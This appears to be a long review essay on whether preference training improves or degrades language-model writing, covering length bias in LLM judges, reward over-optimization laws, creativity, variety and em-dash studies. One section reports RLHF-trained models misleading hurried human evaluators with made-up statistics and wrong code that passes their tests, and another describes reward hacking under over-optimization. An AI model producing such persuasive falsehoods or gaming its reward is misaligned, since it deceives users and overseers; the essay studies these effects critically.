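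log-odds of a win = difference in model strength + φ × tanh( difference in length / its standard deviation ) + adjustment for the instruction

The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's decisions depend on length for that model. Because tanh levels off, the first extra words count most. A length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and one of three standard deviations counts as 0.995. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. As in the 2020 correction, setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate.

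Claude 3 Opus wrote answers about two thirds as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Its win rate was 29.0% before the correction and 40.4% after it. Ignoring the variation between instructions, the length term can be worked out from these two figures:

log-odds of 29.0% = −0.90
log-odds of 40.4% = −0.39
effect of length = −0.90 − (−0.39) = −0.51

A penalty of 0.51 in log-odds lowers a 50% win rate to 38%. Opus still trailed the baseline after the correction, but by less than half as much in log-odds.

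The new rankings of early 2024 favoured models that gave short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues say that this is consistent with their developers having exploited the benchmark's bias towards length. Part of the benefit reported for preference training in those models came from longer answers.

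The correction also made the benchmark harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the two instructions became 41.9% and 51.6%, so asking for detail no longer helped much. Shorter answers still lost some ground, perhaps because they left out useful information. A developer might also try to cheat by cutting off the model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. The researchers slightly limited the size of φ to prevent this.

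They checked the corrected ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.07). Agreement with Arena doesn't prove the bias is gone, because Arena's voters may like long answers too. Arena later introduced a similar correction, called style control, which adds length and the amount of formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists, to the regression that turns votes into ratings.

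These corrections, like the one for the 2020 summaries, may remove part of a real gain, because a regression can't separate useful detail from padding. If length is the only distortion, the true gain lies somewhere between the raw and corrected scores. Some developers now put less weight on such scores. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team chose a final checkpoint that was stronger in mathematics, coding and reasoning over the ones that LLM judges rated highest for chat.

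### More convincing but no more correct

Adjusting for length doesn't help when judges prefer an answer because they haven't noticed that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes this more common. They used two tasks in which every answer is either right or wrong:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice.
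- In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations and then applied PPO. In the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had found that people check code roughly this way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

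Thirty-five readers hired on Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Participants earned more money for correct judgements, nobody saw the same question twice, and the researchers did not reveal which model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
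|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose in every setting, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs.

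On one reading question, the SFT model's argument for a wrong answer was a general one about publishers' costs. The RLHF model's output supported the same answer with quotations full of figures, which Wen and colleagues say were made up, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The RLHF model's wrong programs tended to pass the evaluators' own tests. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions.

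In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the training setup. The program cut the passages so short that, for 86% to 88% of the reading questions, the model could not have determined the right answer. The reward models never received the passage. Training could therefore make the arguments sound more plausible, but could hardly make the answers more accurate.

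The critics repaired these faults in one setting, the reading task with the general reward model, and switched to the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they put the cuts back, accuracy returned to near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. But unlike with the older model, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt might also have mattered.

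Chandna and colleagues found that the code had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They report Wen's defence that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either, and reply that those judges had other help. Their criticism seems right for the reading task. The original result is decent evidence of what happens when a reward can't detect errors, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. A control by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they rewarded the models for actual correctness, correctness improved and wrong answers fooled people far less often.

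Neither team studied prose quality. The result applies most easily to factual writing, where a reader may approve of a paragraph without checking it. For example, labelers preferred InstructGPT to an SFT model that invented facts less often. Ratings by hurried readers are therefore poor evidence that preference training made factual text more accurate. Ratings of the Reddit summaries are less vulnerable to this problem, because labelers could read each short post in full and compare it with a 48-token summary.

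It is less clear that readers can be fooled about style in the same sense, because style has no answer key. Readers might make a similar error if they liked a padded paragraph on first reading and found it irritating on the second, but testing for this would require hurried and unhurried judgements of the same prose. Some of the changes Wen and colleagues describe are improvements in the writing. The SFT model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the RLHF model's arguments were more consistent. Preference training made the prose more coherent, although that coherence also makes a wrong answer more dangerous.

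### The curve of 2020

Length and persuasion mislead the judges themselves. In over-optimization, the judges may be perfectly sound, but the reward model stops predicting what they want.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the reward model predicted more and more wins, but labelers' preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell until the summaries were worse than the references.

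The paper prints some summaries from a model at the far end of this curve, with a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, an employee who watches Netflix all day and a roommate who pockets the rent follow almost the same template, with the same misspellings. They still give the gist of each post, which may be why the reward model scored them highly.

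These summaries are an extreme case of the sameness that critics complain about, and the cause can be traced. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, and the smaller of the two final reward models scored a summary higher about two thirds of the time when an irrelevant "What should I do?" was added to it. The test used a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. A weakness like this is harmless while the model's output stays close to ordinary summaries, but strong optimization can make every text end the same way.

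The 6.7-billion-parameter model that labelers preferred to the reference summaries 70% of the time had a KL divergence of only 14. It was also trained against a better reward model, because the team had collected new labels. In more than 8,000 of the new comparisons, both summaries came from models trained against the earlier reward model, so labelers could reject the habits it had rewarded.

### A formula for the decline

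Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead of people. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" judge, and its scores were treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

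With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Both scores start at zero for the SFT model. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. This β is not the KL penalty's coefficient. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

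Each formula peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N sampling, the peak is at d = α / 2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, and the gain falls to zero at log d = α/β, where the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

An invented example with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 shows the shape for reinforcement learning:

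| KL divergence from the SFT model | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 7.4 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 0.78 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.21 |

A model trained to a KL divergence of 25 is clearly better than the SFT model, but worse than it was at 7.4, so preference training helped overall even though the later part of it did damage. By 100, the model is worse than the SFT model too. The proxy's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady progress.

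Gao and colleagues explain why quality rises and then falls by distinguishing two kinds of error in the proxy. Random noise in its scores slows the improvement but never reverses it. Quality falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about texts unlike those it was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. They also report seeing optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, so length bias and over-optimization are sometimes the same fault.

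Several of their findings bear on whether developers can avoid the decline:

- Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing.
- A larger language model gained less from optimization, since it started out better, but its quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.
- The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not give a better gold score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.
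- Fresh feedback should help. If developers train a new reward model k times along the way, the formula predicts an additional gain of β × d × log k.

In the invented example, training a second reward model at the halfway point to d = 5 would raise the final score from 0.78 to 2.17. This assumes that distances add and that each new reward model is as reliable as the last, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The 2020 team followed the same principle by labelling its latest models' outputs and retraining.

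*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature these methods exploit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a law that combines the KL divergence with the amount of preference data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

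The gold judge in Gao's experiments came from the same model family as the proxies, so human preferences might diverge from a proxy sooner or in other ways. The researchers point out that their setup leaves out mistakes by the human labelers. If people approve of padding or wrong answers, the gold score rises with the proxy score instead of declining.

### How far best-of-N sampling moves a model

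Best-of-N sampling is a gentler method, and its distance from the SFT model can be calculated exactly. Rank all the texts that the SFT model might write by reward score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given text. For the text to win among N candidates, the other N − 1 must all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N places could hold it. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning texts gives

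KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 1.00 | 5.2 |

Each eightfold increase in the number of drafts adds only about 2 to the distance. A program would have to choose among about 3.3 million drafts to reach the 2020 summarization model's distance of 14. The factor N × u^(N−1) can't exceed N, so selecting from 64 drafts can't make any text more than 64 times as likely as before, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

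These distances don't measure how much each method improves the text. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same gain, because some of the changes it makes are unrelated to the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. A KL divergence of 14 after PPO therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has been optimized too far.

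The strongest evidence for preference training from human judgments comes from systems that were not optimized far enough to lose the gains in quality. WebGPT's best system chose among 64 answers, a distance of 3.2, and labelers directly confirmed that the final summarization models had not passed the point where quality falls below the references. Over-optimization does not undermine those results, but it makes it risky to generalize from them to a model trained harder or against a weaker reward model.

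The curve also measures only judges' overall preference, so voice or variety could decline from the first steps of training while the rating is still rising. A critic who cares most about those qualities could then be right that training made the writing worse, even for a model at its peak rating.

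## Fiction, style and variety

Critics of preference training care most about fiction, voice and variety, which the large studies of summaries and everyday answers hardly measured. The evidence against tuned models is much stronger in these areas. But most of it compares a base model with a finished assistant, or an assistant with human writers, so it seldom shows which training stage caused the problems.

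### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, held poetry contests between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two assistants built on it: Meta's chat version and the full version of Tülu 3, which was trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, the researchers picked five poems at random from each model and paid online participants to compare them in pairs. In separate tasks, participants chose the more original poem, the more pleasant poem, or the one they preferred. The model with the top-ranked poem won, because the researchers reasoned that people usually judge art by its best examples.

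| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends by telling the brain to wake up. Tülu's poem calls coffee "a soothing friend" that lifts the fog. The base model's poem is odder and more memorable, although one of its lines barely makes sense.

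Each quality was tested in only four contests, so luck could have affected the results. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about 1.2% of the time (1/3 to the fourth power), so its lead in originality is probably real. If they were equally pleasant, it would win none of the four pleasantness contests about 20% of the time. Its one win out of four for preference is also close to what would be expected by chance. The rankings are better evidence that people disliked its poems, which had a median rank for preference of 10.5 out of 15, where 8 would be the middle.

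The contests also suggest how preference training could make poems less original. Participants' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on such choices would give higher scores to pleasant poems but not to original ones. Each poem had only about eight comparisons per contest, so the rankings are noisy, and the true correlation with pleasantness may be higher.

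The rules also hid a weakness of the base model. West and Potts kept sampling until each model had produced 20 poems of the required four lines, and threw away the rest. Someone who asks a base model for one poem can't count on getting four lines. That doesn't matter much to a writer who samples many drafts and keeps the best, as Gwern does, but it matters to most other users.

### Losing at hide and seek

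West and Potts left the intermediate Tülu checkpoints out of the poetry contests, so the results can't show whether SFT or preference training made the poems less original. But they included those checkpoints in simpler tests of unpredictability.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the tuned models chose 7 far too often. The base models also chose 7 slightly too often, but the tuned models' choices were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread. The SFT checkpoint was the closest to even among the tuned models. Adjusting the temperature didn't solve the problem.

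When asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models most often gave ten different ones. A fair generator does that only about once in 650 attempts, though the result looks random to people. It produces about three repeats in ten draws, and the base models repeated numbers about as often.

The researchers then had the models play two games against a program that knew the probability of each move the models might make. In hide and seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. In rock paper scissors, it played the move that beat the model's most likely one. A model's score is the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost. A perfectly random player would score 71.4 at hide and seek and 0 at rock paper scissors.

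| Llama 3.1 version | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tülu after SFT and DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Tülu after all stages | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |

SFT and DPO each lowered the score in all four columns. In hide and seek, SFT accounts for more than half of the total loss (58% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger). In rock paper scissors, it accounts for only 21% and 34%, and DPO accounts for most of the rest. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Preference training and imitating demonstrations therefore both made these models more predictable, and which had the larger effect depended on the game.

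These results apply to prose only by analogy. A model that always hides in the same place resembles one that always opens a story in the same way, but its choice of hiding place doesn't show how well it writes. *Mind the Gap* found that stories lost the most variety at the DPO step, which is more direct evidence against preference training. The near-identical summaries that Kirk and colleagues got after RLHF are further evidence against it.

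### How surprising is the next sentence?

Surprise within a single story is closer to what a reader notices than variety across many outputs. Literary critics have long valued ambiguity and gaps that readers must fill. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tried to measure something similar in 28 open models. Sui gave each model the beginning of a published story, had it write the next sentence, and compared that sentence with the author's. The stories came from *The New Yorker* and workshops for skilled writers.

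The simplest measure is surprisal, the SFT loss (−log p) averaged over the tokens in a sentence, so less probable wording scores higher. Each model scored both its own sentence and the author's. The table gives the author's surprisal divided by the model's for some of the *New Yorker* results.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
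| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

Human authors' sentences were already about twice as surprising to base models as the models' own. Tuning widened the gap for most models, but only a little for the larger OLMo 2 and not for Llama or Mistral. Sui concludes that the loss is a design choice rather than an inevitable result of tuning.

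Having each model score its own sentences skews the comparison. A model generates text to which it assigns a high probability, so its own sentences will score as unsurprising. To check this, Sui had the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B score sentences by four other tuned models. The human authors' sentences were still more surprising, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16, so most of the original gap came from models scoring their own sentences.

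The self-scored figures, which average a model's surprisal at its own output, still estimate how widely the model spreads its choices. They fell significantly after tuning in 18 of 22 comparisons. This is good evidence that tuned models choose from a narrower range of sentences, but much weaker evidence that a reader would find any one of those sentences more predictable.

A second measure held up better under the independent scorer. It captures how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence:

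reliance on the story = average of [ log p(token given the story and the sentence so far) − log p(token given only the sentence so far) ]

For the *New Yorker* stories, knowing the story made a typical token of the author's sentence about 3.7 times as probable (e^1.31), and a typical token of a model's sentence 5.6 to 6.9 times as probable (e^1.73 to e^1.93). The models tended to continue with what the story had already suggested and introduced less that was new than the authors did.

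Preference training may have had little to do with that. Sui ran the independent check only on tuned models, so it can't show whether they were worse than their base versions. When models scored themselves, tuning widened this second gap significantly in 14 of 22 comparisons, but narrowed it for Qwen3 4B. In one of the larger increases, OLMo 3 7B's gap grew from 1.81 to 2.20, so about four fifths of it existed before tuning. Sui suggests that base models already have the gap because so much of their pretraining data is expository web text.

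The study also doesn't compare SFT with preference training. Sui attributes the push towards safe, typical outputs to RLHF's KL penalty and to reward models that favour confident answers. The KL explanation fits poorly with how the penalty works, since it pulls the model back towards the SFT model it started from. But Kirk and colleagues found less variety with a stronger penalty, so Sui could still be right about the effect, though the study didn't test it.

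More surprising sentences also aren't necessarily better. Sui scored the passages with an automatic judge of writing quality, and the scores had an average correlation with surprisal of 0.07 for the authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models'. A correlation of 0.11 means that surprisal accounts for about 1% of the variation in quality. In around a third of cases, quality peaked at a high level of surprisal and then declined, as one might expect, since nonsense is also surprising.

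### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether assistants can write literary prose that readers prefer to a skilled person's. Their paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, is the largest of these studies with human judges. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writers had 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in a prompt.

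The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. The writers never judged their own work. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

The researchers also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, and trained the model to recreate the passage from its description. They left out the passages that the test excerpts were based on.

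The paper reports its results mainly as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Its ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. In a choice between two, the second figure is the reciprocal of the first, so if p is the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt,

odds ratio = ( p / (1 − p) )²

An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means p = 58%, which matches the probability the paper gives for that result. The same conversion works for the others:

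| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Prompted models: AI chosen | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

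Before the assistants were fine-tuned, the trained writers chose the human excerpt nearly three times as often as the AI one. The paper calls this a six- to eight-fold preference, but those figures are odds ratios. This is the best evidence in these studies that finished assistants write poor literary prose by default, at least by the standards of people who write it seriously. General readers, however, thought the assistants' excerpts were better written than those by people from the country's top writing programmes.

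The experts' comments explain part of the difference. In one excerpt, modelled on the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man comes out to everyone he knows by email and gets a mild response. GPT-4o's version compared the weeks that followed to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ended by stating that this was a hero's journey without a villain. All three experts preferred the human version, complaining that GPT-4o's comparisons were strained and that its ending explained what the reader had just read.

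The fine-tuned model's version of the same scene is crude, funny and full of internet slang, and the same number of experts unanimously preferred it to the human version. Several of their comments praised its narrative voice. In another pair of samples, a woman gives birth alone in winter and loses the child. A prompted model compared the baby's life to a candle in the wind and the stillness to a shroud. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had the mother fill "the biggest rice bowl" with water and put it on to boil.

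An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were less likely to choose excerpts that the detector scored as more machine-like. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that relationship before fine-tuning, but its share afterwards could be zero. Clichés therefore explain part of the writers' dislike, but most of it remains unexplained.

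### What fine-tuning on novels can show

Fine-tuning on an author's books is a form of SFT, so the trained writers' shift towards the AI excerpts counts as a success for imitating exceptionally good prose. It also shows that GPT-4o's earlier training had not destroyed its ability to write well. Whatever made it write so often about shrouds and candles had set a default that training on one author's books could override. How much the author had written made almost no difference to the result. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words.

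If preference training produced that default, the damage is real but easy to repair. The study can't show whether it did, because it includes no base model or SFT checkpoint. The clichés could have come from preference training, from demonstrations written in an assistant's voice, or from the large amount of mediocre fiction on the web. GPT-4o's developers used all three kinds of training data, or close substitutes, as makers of chat assistants normally do.

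The study also measured the effect of fine-tuning less precisely than the rise from 27% to 58% suggests. The first figure averages three models over 50 authors, while the second comes from one model and 30 authors. The fine-tuned models contributed only one excerpt per author, so all the results in the right half of the table depend on 30 short texts. For the trained writers, the 95% confidence interval around 58% is about 52% to 63%. The paper also reports that the fine-tuned models won more than half of their comparisons on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but 21 general readers and only three trained writers judged each pair, so that figure mostly reflects general readers' taste.

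The task favoured the fine-tuned models. They had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 samples and were imitating someone else instead of using their own voices. The 450-word excerpts were also too short to test plot. The result shows that a model can produce a page of convincing literary prose when it has a specific master to copy and a detailed plan to follow.

The disagreement between the two groups is more relevant to preference training, because developers mostly collect judgements from people who resemble the general readers. Each pair in the prompted condition had 19 general readers and three trained ones. If a developer pooled all their choices, the AI excerpts would win:

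share choosing the AI excerpt = (19 × 57.4% + 3 × 26.5%) / 22 = 53.2%

A reward model trained on this pool would, on average, score the assistants' default prose about 0.13 points above the human writers' prose, and the averaging would hide the experts' strong objections. At the optimum of the 2020 summarization objective, where β was 0.05, even that small gap would make the assistants' style about 13 times as likely relative to the alternative.

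General readers also agreed very little with each other about which prompted excerpt was better written. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.08 out of 1, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Such inconsistent judgements are a poor guide for training, although a slight overall preference can still show up across thousands of choices. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon mention a similar result from a *New York Times* quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones.

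Anyone who claims that training made the prose worse has to specify who is judging it. Trained writers found the assistants' literary prose clearly worse than their peers', while ordinary educated readers slightly preferred it. Neither group compared it with a base model's writing, so even the trained writers' judgment can't show that the prose got worse during training.

### Counting em dashes

Mannerisms are easier to trace than quality because a program can count them. The best known is the em dash, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in short essays on everyday topics by 12 tuned models. Each model wrote once without restrictions and once when told to write in plain paragraphs without markdown, the code that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. The table shows some of the results, in em dashes per 1,000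 words.

| Model | No restrictions | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 |

Preference training does not always encourage em dashes. Freeburg compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning and found 4 em dashes in 8,186 words by the base model and none in 9,241 words by the tuned one. Tuning also reduced the number of headings, lists and other markdown features from 28 to 5.

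Four em dashes, all in the base model's essays, are weak evidence of a difference. If tuning had no effect, all four would fall in those essays by chance about 5% of the time. The evidence that the tuned models rarely use em dashes is stronger, because two of them produced none in about 40,000 words. Later training probably removed em dashes from this model family's writing, and it certainly didn't introduce them.

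Freeburg theorizes that models learn to use em dashes in pretraining, from web text that uses various dashes to mark the boundaries between sections and list items. Later training amplifies or suppresses the habit. Telling a model to avoid markdown removes headings and bullet points but often leaves em dashes, because they are also ordinary punctuation. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words after being explicitly told not to use any.

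The claim that OpenAI's later training amplified em dash use is an inference from differences between companies. Freeburg had no access to OpenAI's base models, so GPT-4.1 might have used em dashes just as freely before tuning. Freeburg also uses "RLHF" as shorthand for everything after pretraining, including SFT, and admits that the theory is hard to disprove, since it can explain frequent em dashes as amplification by later training and their absence as suppression. Freeburg also discusses another explanation, that the models learned the habit from digitized books of the nineteenth century, when writers used the mark more.

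OpenAI's own models offer the clearest sign that developers can control such habits. GPT-5.4 used 87% fewer em dashes than GPT-4.1. Freeburg also cites a post by Sam Altman acknowledging that OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT's use of them in response to users' preferences. If so, preferences affected the punctuation, though OpenAI could have made the adjustment at any stage of training.

Some good human writers use more em dashes than GPT-4.1 does, so a high count isn't a defect in itself. Across eight published essays by people, the rate ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words and averaged 3.23. Readers object because they see the same habit everywhere. As with lost variety, a labeler who compares single answers has no reason to penalize this repetition.

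### Learning from editors

If the problem is whose choices developers collect, then choices by better judges should improve a model's prose. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tested this with professional editing. They started with 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by language models, each of which an expert had edited to improve the writing. Each original and its edit form a pair, with the edited version treated as the better one, and both versions have quality scores from 1 to 10. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs.

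A reward model can learn more about prose from an edit than from an ordinary comparison. When a language model writes both outputs in a comparison, they may share the same faults, and the labeler still has to pick one. If both stories end with an explanation of their meaning, choosing between them can't teach a model to leave it out, but an editor can delete it. The edited version then becomes the preferred text, and it differs from the original only where the editor saw a problem.

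To test the reward models, the team assembled 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets, about 59% of them by experts and the rest by the public. The best reward model matched 74% of these judgements. General-purpose language models used as judges, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were at best a few points more accurate than guessing. Their accuracy was especially low when one text was by a person and the other by a model. In one example, a model rated its own restaurant scene above a passage by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature, and praised the emotional depth of its own version.

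That result weakens much of the evidence that preference training improved creative writing, because LLM judges measured the largest reported gains, and their approval of a story is weak evidence that a good editor would approve of it. The gains may still be real. Studies of preference training usually compare one model's text with another's, where these judges were less unreliable, and human experts confirmed the smaller gains for Chinese greetings.

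The team also trained a model on the experts' individual edits so that it could find weak phrases in a draft, suggest replacements and put together a revised paragraph. It produced several revisions of each draft, and the team used the reward model to select among them, which is best-of-N sampling applied to editing. Nine experienced writers then judged texts written for fiction, non-fiction and marketing prompts. They preferred the text with the higher reward score 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point.

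The 2020 reward model predicted labelers' choices between Reddit summaries about as well, but it had trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but 1,000 professional edits were evidently enough to teach a model something about what experienced writers like. This counts against the view that good prose is too subjective to learn from preferences.

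This result doesn't yet show that preference training can produce such prose. The team used the reward model only to choose among revisions, not to train the writing model. The model that wrote the revisions had learned by imitating editors, so the quality of the final text is partly due to demonstrations. Reinforcement learning would also optimise for the reward model's score much more strongly than choosing among a few candidates does. A reward model trained on only 1,000 examples might soon end up rewarding some mannerism instead of good prose, as happened with the early Reddit summaries.

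The fine-tuning experiment suggests that prose written to suit editors need not put off general readers, who also liked the assistants' default style. Training on good novelists won over the trained writers and raised the AI excerpts' share of general readers' choices from 57% to 70%. With both groups counted together, the AI's share rose for 24 of the 30 authors, by a median of 13.4 percentage points. General readers seem to have accepted the clichés in the default style without being particularly attached to them. If that holds beyond short excerpts, a developer could pay for expert judgements of prose without making the writing less appealing to ordinary users.
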